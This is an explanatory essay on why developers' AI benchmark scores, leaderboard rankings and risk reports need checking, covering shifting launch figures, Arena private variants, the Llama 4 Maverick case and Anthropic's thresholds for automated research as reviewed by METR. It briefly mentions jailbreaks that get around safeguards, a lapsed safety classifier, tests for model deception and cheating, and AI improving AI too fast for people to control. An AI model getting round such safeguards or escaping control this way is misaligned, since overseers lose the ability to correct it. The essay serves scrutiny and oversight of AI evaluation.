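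OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that the agreement was only verbal. Elliot Glazer, who worked on FrontierMath, believed that OpenAI had kept the agreement and that the score was legitimate. But in a comment quoted by Romer in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it finished its own evaluation. A weaker checkpoint and less computing power could explain the later gap without any cheating.

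Developers' FrontierMath scores and outsiders' reruns were both less reliable than they looked. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A rerun can catch a mistake in the developer's measurement, but faulty problems affect both scores.

Reruns also do little to detect contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions in training. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did much worse on programming problems published after their release or training cut-off dates. An outsider who reran only the older problems would have confirmed the high scores.

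### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Some scores in OpenAI's September 3, 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed several times within about a day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the announcement. The table adds the figures from a later copy of the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model and test | First version | Changed to | Later copy |
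|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucinations (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucinations (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
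| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The FrontierMath changes for Fable 5.1 were larger than that, but Tier 4 has only 43 problems. Two of them are public, and the published scores appear to be fractions of the remaining 41. If so, each problem is worth about 2.4 points, and Fable's drop from 87.8% to 78% amounts to four problems.

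The changes did not all favour OpenAI. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and both changes on HealthBench helped Anthropic. When OpenAI later corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, the model's HealthBench Professional score rose from the launch page's 63.4% to 64.7%. This looks more like a rushed launch than a plan to deceive, although the temporary changes to the FrontierMath scores made Astra look better.

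OpenAI's reasons for the ExploitBench change are hard to reconcile. This internal version of the test asks models to exploit 20 recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy for Sol. But in a footnote to the launch page, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit that customers using maximum effort would not face. Readers cannot tell which figure is fairer.

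Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the system card did not always explain the tests properly. They found "barely any details" on the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. If there were about 100 items, a 4.2% error rate would have a standard error of 2 points, so a change to 2% could easily be chance. If there were 1,000, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and OpenAI would need another explanation.

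Reuel and Hardy also suspected the company of rerunning tests under different conditions to get better scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised, since checkpoints and settings often keep changing until the last days before a launch. Chen wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revise a score.

The most widely quoted score was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which Astra reached only with the stronger of ARC Prize's two harnesses. It scored 62.7% with the standard one. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result with the stronger harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% came from the slightly lower "high" effort setting. OpenAI discloses that it reports the best score at any effort level, so it probably just picked the higher number.

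The comparison with the previous model was more misleading than the 99.9%. OpenAI's table puts GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the same row, but The Next Web points out that this score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the new model scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched figures.

Within a week, an outside group, Artificial Analysis (2026), had checked some of the other scores. It measured Astra at 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in one setup and 56% in another, compared with OpenAI's 57.9%. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol, but Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol, which reverses their ranking.

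### How test conditions move a score

The harness probably matters most on tests that require tools. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. But on GPQA Diamond, different prompts and settings gave one model average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Epoch AI's GPQA comparison may have turned out so well for the developers because the setup has little influence on that benchmark.

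A developer may know best how to get the most out of its model, so a custom harness can be legitimate, but it makes comparisons difficult. The software engineer Alejandro Cuadron tested o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI did. Reiter (2025) thought OpenAI's changes to the test could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

Allowing more attempts raises a score if one success is enough. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The figures for Sol were 55.9% and 68.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the share solved within k attempts would be

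1 − (1 − p)^k

For Sol and four attempts, this gives 96%. Sol's actual score is far lower, presumably because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Readers therefore cannot convert a four-attempt score into a single-attempt score, and the developer has to publish the one they need. Averaging several attempts, by contrast, reduces the noise without raising the expected score.

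The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the stronger harness, effort made little difference, and the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. Knowing the effort setting is therefore of little use to readers who don't also know the harness.

Reporting the best result across several settings also tends to inflate the score by chance. If a developer tries six equally good settings, and each run has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 points too high. That is enough to decide many comparisons between leading models.

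The choice of checkpoint can affect scores even more, as it did with the two versions of o3. Meta likewise promoted Llama 4 in 2025 with scores from a version it had not released to developers.

A lower outside score does not necessarily mean the developer exaggerated, because outsiders also make mistakes, and theirs tend to lower the score. Many outsiders test open models through companies that host them. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and one ran a model at the same effort whatever the tester had requested. Developers also know which features their models need. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on a test of customer-service tasks through the company's own interface than through the standard one.

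A fair report has to include all four conditions: the harness and its tools, the number of attempts and how the developer combined them, the effort setting with any limits on time or length, and the exact checkpoint. It should also include the version of the test and whether the developer left out any problems. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems would be 67% on the full set if the missing ones counted as failures.

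When a developer compares its model with others, readers also need to know who tested the rival models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight gave scores from rerunning all the compared models under one setup, while 22 included scores copied from elsewhere. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, but small changes in the test setup can affect scores, even within one model family. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found this for the smaller reasoning models based on DeepSeek R1 in *Evaluation is All You Need*, and they argue that it makes many claimed improvements hard to reproduce.

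### When a self-reported score is safe to use

A self-reported score is accurate enough to show roughly how well a released model does on a question-and-answer test. If a developer reports 85% on GPQA Diamond, the score from an outside rerun will probably be within a few points of that. A single best guess might be a point lower than the reported score. This advice is based on one benchmark and one model per developer, so it may not hold for less prominent models.

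On tests that involve tools, a developer's score is best read as the model's result in one particular setup. It is useful to customers using the same harness, effort setting and checkpoint. For most other people, it is closer to an upper limit. If the developer does not describe the setup, there is little reason to expect anyone else to get the same score.

Rankings need more caution. Chan thought that large differences between models are credible, but that differences in method and selective reporting often outweigh small ones. Later figures support this. Astra still led Sol on ARC-AGI-3 after a change of harness lowered its score by 37 points, but its 1.4-point lead on DeepSWE became a 4-point deficit when someone else ran the test. A lead of less than about 5 points is weak evidence unless one party ran both models under the same conditions and the test had enough questions to tell them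 apart.

Scores for unreleased models should stay provisional until someone has tested the version that customers get. For released models, outside results are often available within days or weeks, though *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that these are not the scores people cite most often.

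## How can developers influence a public leaderboard?

A leaderboard run by an outsider should spare readers much of this checking, since one party tests every model the same way, but developers still choose which models to enter, and some test many versions privately first. The best-documented case is LMArena, which ranks chatbots by popular vote. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a University of California, Berkeley project, and is now a company called Arena.

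### From votes to a score

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank athletes. It gives each model a score R, and on Arena's scale the chance that model A beats model B is

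P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. Each result implies a gap of 100 points, so if C has 1,000 points, B has 1,100 and A has 1,200. No votes have compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 76% of the time. If A then wins only 70 of 100 votes against C, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, and the best fit has smaller gaps.

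Small differences in score mean very little. A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51.4% of its votes.

Arena also adjusts the votes. An option called style control estimates how much voters favour long or heavily formatted answers and removes that effect from the scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many other corrections. In July 2025 Arena started giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, and strengthened its filters against repeated prompts and users who ask a model its name. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from some ordinary chats that it turns into battles. Voters there favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena corrects for both biases.

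### Private variants and access to votes

These corrections do not deal with a developer that enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals.

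"The Leaderboard Illusion" used a sample of Arena battles from early 2025 to identify models that companies were testing anonymously. Meta had 27 on the main board shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the board for models that process images. Google had 10 on the main board. The paper found none from academic labs. Arena showed developers their private scores and did not require them to publish any.

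Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so its critics had some reason to call the practice undisclosed.

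Private testing also gives a developer data. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it, and when Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This was partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

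The data can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. That objection is fair, but some benefit on the leaderboard seems likely because, according to the researchers, ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's.

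### The best of 27 variants

Even if all 27 of Meta's variants had been equally good, luck would have raised the best score, as it does when a developer reports the best of several settings. If the errors in the 27 scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 2.0 standard errors above the variants' true level.

For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The best of 27 equally strong variants would therefore gain about 22 and 13 points from luck, respectively.

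Arena estimates a similar gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 from this formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from simulations, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures cannot both follow from the same assumptions, because testing more variants should raise the gain. Arena complained that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary, and this seems to be right.

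Even a dozen points can move a model several places. Singh and colleagues entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

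Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If the old votes still count, this happens gradually. A 13-point boost from 3,000 votes falls to 6.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1.3 after 27,000. Discarding the pre-release votes would remove the boost at once.

In practice the variants differ in quality, and then most of the winner's advantage may be real. Let σ be the standard error of each score and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true levels. The winner of 27 will on average score 2.0 × √(σ² + τ²) above the variants' average, of which

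2.0 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

is luck. If σ is 6.3 points and τ is 20, the winner scores 42 points above average, and only 4 of those are luck. Arena defends private testing on these grounds, as a way for companies to find their best models. Cohere's other experiment fits this picture. It entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

However, "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters, which is not the same as most accurate or most useful at work. And customers benefit only if the developer releases the version that won.

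### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and promoted its second place on Arena. The version that ranked second, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was tuned for conversation by Meta and was different from the model people could download.

| Ranking | Version | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, without style control | Experimental | 2nd |
| Arena, with style control | Experimental | 5th |
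| Arena, about a week after launch | Released | 32nd |
| Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks | Released | 15th of 101 |

The first three rankings come from The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) and the last from Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The drop from 2nd to 32nd looks worse than it was because neighbouring models often had very close scores. But the experimental version had clearly learned what voters like. It gave long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoji in the more than 2,000 of its battles that Arena published.

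Meta openly labelled the version it entered "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta failed to make clear that the ranking did not apply to the downloadable model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality users saw on services that had not finished setting up the model. Neither statement explains why Meta released a different version from the one it entered.

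Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was more candid when he left the company. The Decoder quotes him telling the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, which suggests the problem went beyond Arena. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

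### Arena's rules in late 2026

After the Maverick affair, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to tighten the rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use, except for those about to be released. For these, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the public leaderboard unless Meta had released it too.

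Developers may still test multiple variants in private, with no fixed limit, and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a cap of three variants at a time. With three equally good variants, the highest score would on average be only about 0.85 standard errors above their true score. But a developer could get around the cap by testing three more later.

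Arena's main safeguard against lucky scores is a "preliminary" label. Since September 2025, it has applied this label to the score of any model that was tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough. In its earlier reply to the study, Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

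A model can also change after its release. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of US export controls, and brought it back on July 1 with new safety filters. Arena then recalculated the model's scores on four boards using only votes from July 1 onward, presumably because the filters could affect its answers.

Arena also has a financial reason to keep large developers happy, because it sells detailed evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Generous private testing is one way to do that. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026 and that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, and none of this shows that it favours its customers.

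### Bets on first place

Polymarket has run a series of markets on which company has the best AI model, and several pay out based on Arena's text leaderboard. Google won one of these markets at the end of 2025, which had $2.4 million in trades, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* The market used the scores with style control on. If two companies had tied, the one whose name came first in the alphabet would have won, so Anthropic would have beaten Google.

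The rules changed in 2026. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* now resolves by place on the leaderboard. Ties are broken by unrounded score, and alphabetical order is used only if those scores are also equal. Arena lets models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap, so this market can pay out on a difference that Arena treats as a tie. A lucky gain of 13 points could easily decide the outcome. The rules also do not exclude preliminary scores, and a developer that has tested a model in private knows roughly how it will do before other traders can.

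Style control can also change the winner. It was on for the June market, but Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* requires it to be off. Changing this setting moved the experimental Maverick from second to fifth.

News reports tend to omit such details. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model of October 2026, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. The article presented these odds as a measure of the companies' technical strength and did not mention how the market would resolve. If the market used Arena, as the other markets did, the odds are weak evidence of which company has the most capable model.

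商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a market on another leaderboard, in which Kalshi users bet on which company will lead LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. on December 31, 2026. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models cannot memorise the answers. Later corrections to the leaderboard will not count, and if a company without a contract comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. This is plausible, since Abacus.AI, which has no contract, had a model in fifth place in August.

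### Submitted and organiser-run results

On several leaderboards for coding agents, including SWE-bench's, developers have run the test themselves and sent in the results. This keeps the organiser's costs low and lets a small team enter an agent that nobody else knows how to operate. The organiser can ask for the agent's code changes and check that they pass the tests, which makes it hard to invent a score. But the developer still chooses the harness and can run the test several times and submit only the best run, and the organiser can't tell from the submitted files how many other runs there were.

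ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI run tests themselves, so a developer can't misreport the result or quietly give its own model better conditions than its rivals. The organiser's choices then matter more. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently with ARC Prize's two harnesses. Organisers also make mistakes. When Llama 4 came out, Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". After it started accepting them, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index.

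Contamination remains a problem, so organisers try to keep some questions secret. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that about 60% of the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's index uses private questions or held-out answers. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth under the new version. Training on public test questions would explain the fall, but so would a change in the subjects tested. The physicist Stephen Hsu thought Chinese labs had simply given less priority to mathematics and science.

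Keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Developers may still see the questions, because an organiser usually has to send them through the developer's servers to test a closed model.

Organisers also depend on developers for early access to models. Artificial Analysis tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon before its release, and Google cited the model's first-place ranking in the second sentence of its announcement. Readers had to trust Google that the public version would be the same as the one tested.

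## What can a reader check in a system card or risk report?

Benchmarks and leaderboards rank models by skill, but to find out how dangerous a model is, people usually have to read the developer's own system card or risk report. They can check only part of it.

System cards grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They suggested that developers publish a page or two with each trained model, stating its intended use, describing the test data and showing how accuracy varied between groups of people, for example by age and gender. One of their worked examples was a smile detector.

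A 2026 system card typically contains capability scores, tests of skills that could do harm in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, tests for deception and cheating, a description of the safeguards, and the developer's decision on each capability threshold. Some cards also contain passages by outside evaluators. A risk report covers several models and can include models that the developer never releases to the public. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, had 104 pages, and its second, from August, had 186.

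### What readers can test and what they have to believe

Anyone with access to a released model can test claims about its behaviour, such as how often it invents facts or whether it refuses dangerous requests. A single working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) disproves a claim that the safeguards stop everything, but many failed attempts do not prove it. The reader may also be testing a different checkpoint from the one the card describes.

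Many of the most important claims rest on internal evidence. For the August report, Anthropic used CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for "Model 2", a stronger model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders don't have access to the problems or to Model 2, and they cannot tell whether 85% is the right threshold.

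A passage by an outside evaluator does not always fill this gap. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR (2026), which based its assessment primarily on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the evidence either, so even a perfectly honest report can be wrong. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that are supposed to catch dangerous requests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its February rating of the risk of people making known chemical or biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

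Other claims, such as a rating of "low" risk, are judgements. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so two people could agree on every fact and still choose different ratings. Readers can at least check whether the reasoning is consistent. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models doing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one component, and Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had rated one component, somebody deliberately making a model misaligned, as "low" by itself.

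### Missing and late cards

Readers can also check whether a card exists. In 2025, several prominent models came out without one:

| Model | Release | Card | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | The release was experimental, and a card would follow with general availability |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No separate card | The model was not a frontier model |
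| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

The explanations Google and OpenAI gave TechCrunch each depend on a term that the company defines. People could already use the "experimental" Gemini, so any risk from the model existed whatever Google called the release. OpenAI had a better argument, since it already offered more capable models than GPT-4.1, but "not a frontier model" is a claim about capability that a card would help readers judge. The xAI adviser's statement had no published evidence behind it until the company released results six weeks after launch.

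The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more systematically by scoring each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the model after release. In the 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the use and effects of their models.

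Part of that fall may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one. IBM's score of 95 therefore suggests that readers will have more material to check, but they would still need to check it.

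The safety commitments behind the cards have also become weaker. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on a third-party review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. For example, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the fixed AI Safety Levels, the categories for radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyber operations, and the checkpoints based on computing power. In place of the fixed levels, Anthropic now aims to make a "strong argument" that risks are under control.

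Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also decides whether its own argument is strong. He accepts that developers need some freedom to relax their rules, because nobody will adopt a strict rule they can never loosen. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it, because otherwise readers learn about the danger and the new definition at the same time.

### How a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold

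Developers write thresholds in words, and usually no test measures them directly. For example, a developer can't safely test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon by having a novice make one. The developer instead tests the model on easier tasks that a dangerous model should almost certainly manage. If the model fails, the developer can rule out the danger with some confidence, but passing is much weaker evidence of danger because harmless models may pass too.

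Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time. Then

P(dangerous, if it fails) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1%

P(dangerous, if it passes) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

When a model passes the tests, the developer can truthfully say it cannot rule out the danger, even though it thinks the model is probably harmless. To say the model has "crossed" the threshold, the developer would need to think the danger much more probable. The gap between the two statements grows as models get better, because more harmless models pass the same tests.

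Outside evaluators run into the same problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the mistakes it had seen, the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

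When a developer's tests are no longer conclusive, it can write harder ones, ask its researchers for their opinions, or look for signs that development has sped up. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether to approve the risk report. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already create.

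### "Very low" risk in February

Anthropic's statements about automated research and development (R&D) show how much can change between one document and the next. The worry is that AI could take over the work of improving AI and make progress too fast for people to control. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field.

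Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule out much. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic instead relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have chosen this most reassuring answer while putting the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

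Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

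METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five people, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was more worried about the survey's design. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. It also told respondents that the survey was a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and it described the key table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

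Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because AI could not fully automate research. METR also objected to this argument, saying that AI could already speed up progress enormously if it ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. This objection would have applied even if the survey had been perfect.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic wrote the report. METR's updated review left out its complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

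So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but readers could not have learned that from its argument. They could have learned something from the lack of public reports, which anyone can check. This only works for a model that outsiders have used for a while, and Model 2 will never be one.

### "Less than a factor of 2" in August

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and Model 2. In it, the company rated the risk from automated R&D as "low". This looks like a step up from February, but the blog post on the report describes the rating as staying at "low". Both descriptions have some basis, because Anthropic had also written in February that the risk was "low for the time being".

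Anthropic had changed the threshold as well. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. Version 3.0 of the policy had asked whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the new version, which a company can meet in either of two ways:

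- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects that progress is twice as fast as the baseline. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The baseline used to be a fixed period, 2018 to 2024, and outsiders can look up what happened then. Anthropic now compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Only Anthropic can estimate how fast it would have moved without Claude.

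Doubling the pace of progress is also harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose half of a project's time goes to training runs that AI cannot shorten, and AI lets people do the other half twice as fast. The project then takes 75% as long, and progress is only 1.33 times as fast.

Anthropic meant the doubling as an early warning of the outcome it fears most, a feedback loop that improves AI by a factor of a thousand to ten billion within a year. A finding that current risk is low therefore doesn't mean that a company is below the threshold.

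Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from the figures in it that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, two years of baseline progress would take about 371 days, compared with 365 at a factor of 2, a difference far too small for any measure of AI progress to detect.

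"Less than 2" accurately described the central estimate, but it was misleading. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97, or that the company thought it might be over the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July 15 models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

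### The threshold in the share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks in a prospectus, where false statements can have legal consequences. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened in the past. It added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that the company had not yet designated any current model as exceeding it and was still assessing the data.
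- On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed the sentence about current models.

The day before that last filing, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company. Set side by side, the whole series looks like this:

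| Date and document | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic's risk report | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Risk very low |
| Spring, METR's review | The same models | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| August, Anthropic's risk report | Models as of July 15 | Risk low, acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| November 5, METR's review | Models as of July 15 | Risk low, threshold plausibly crossed |
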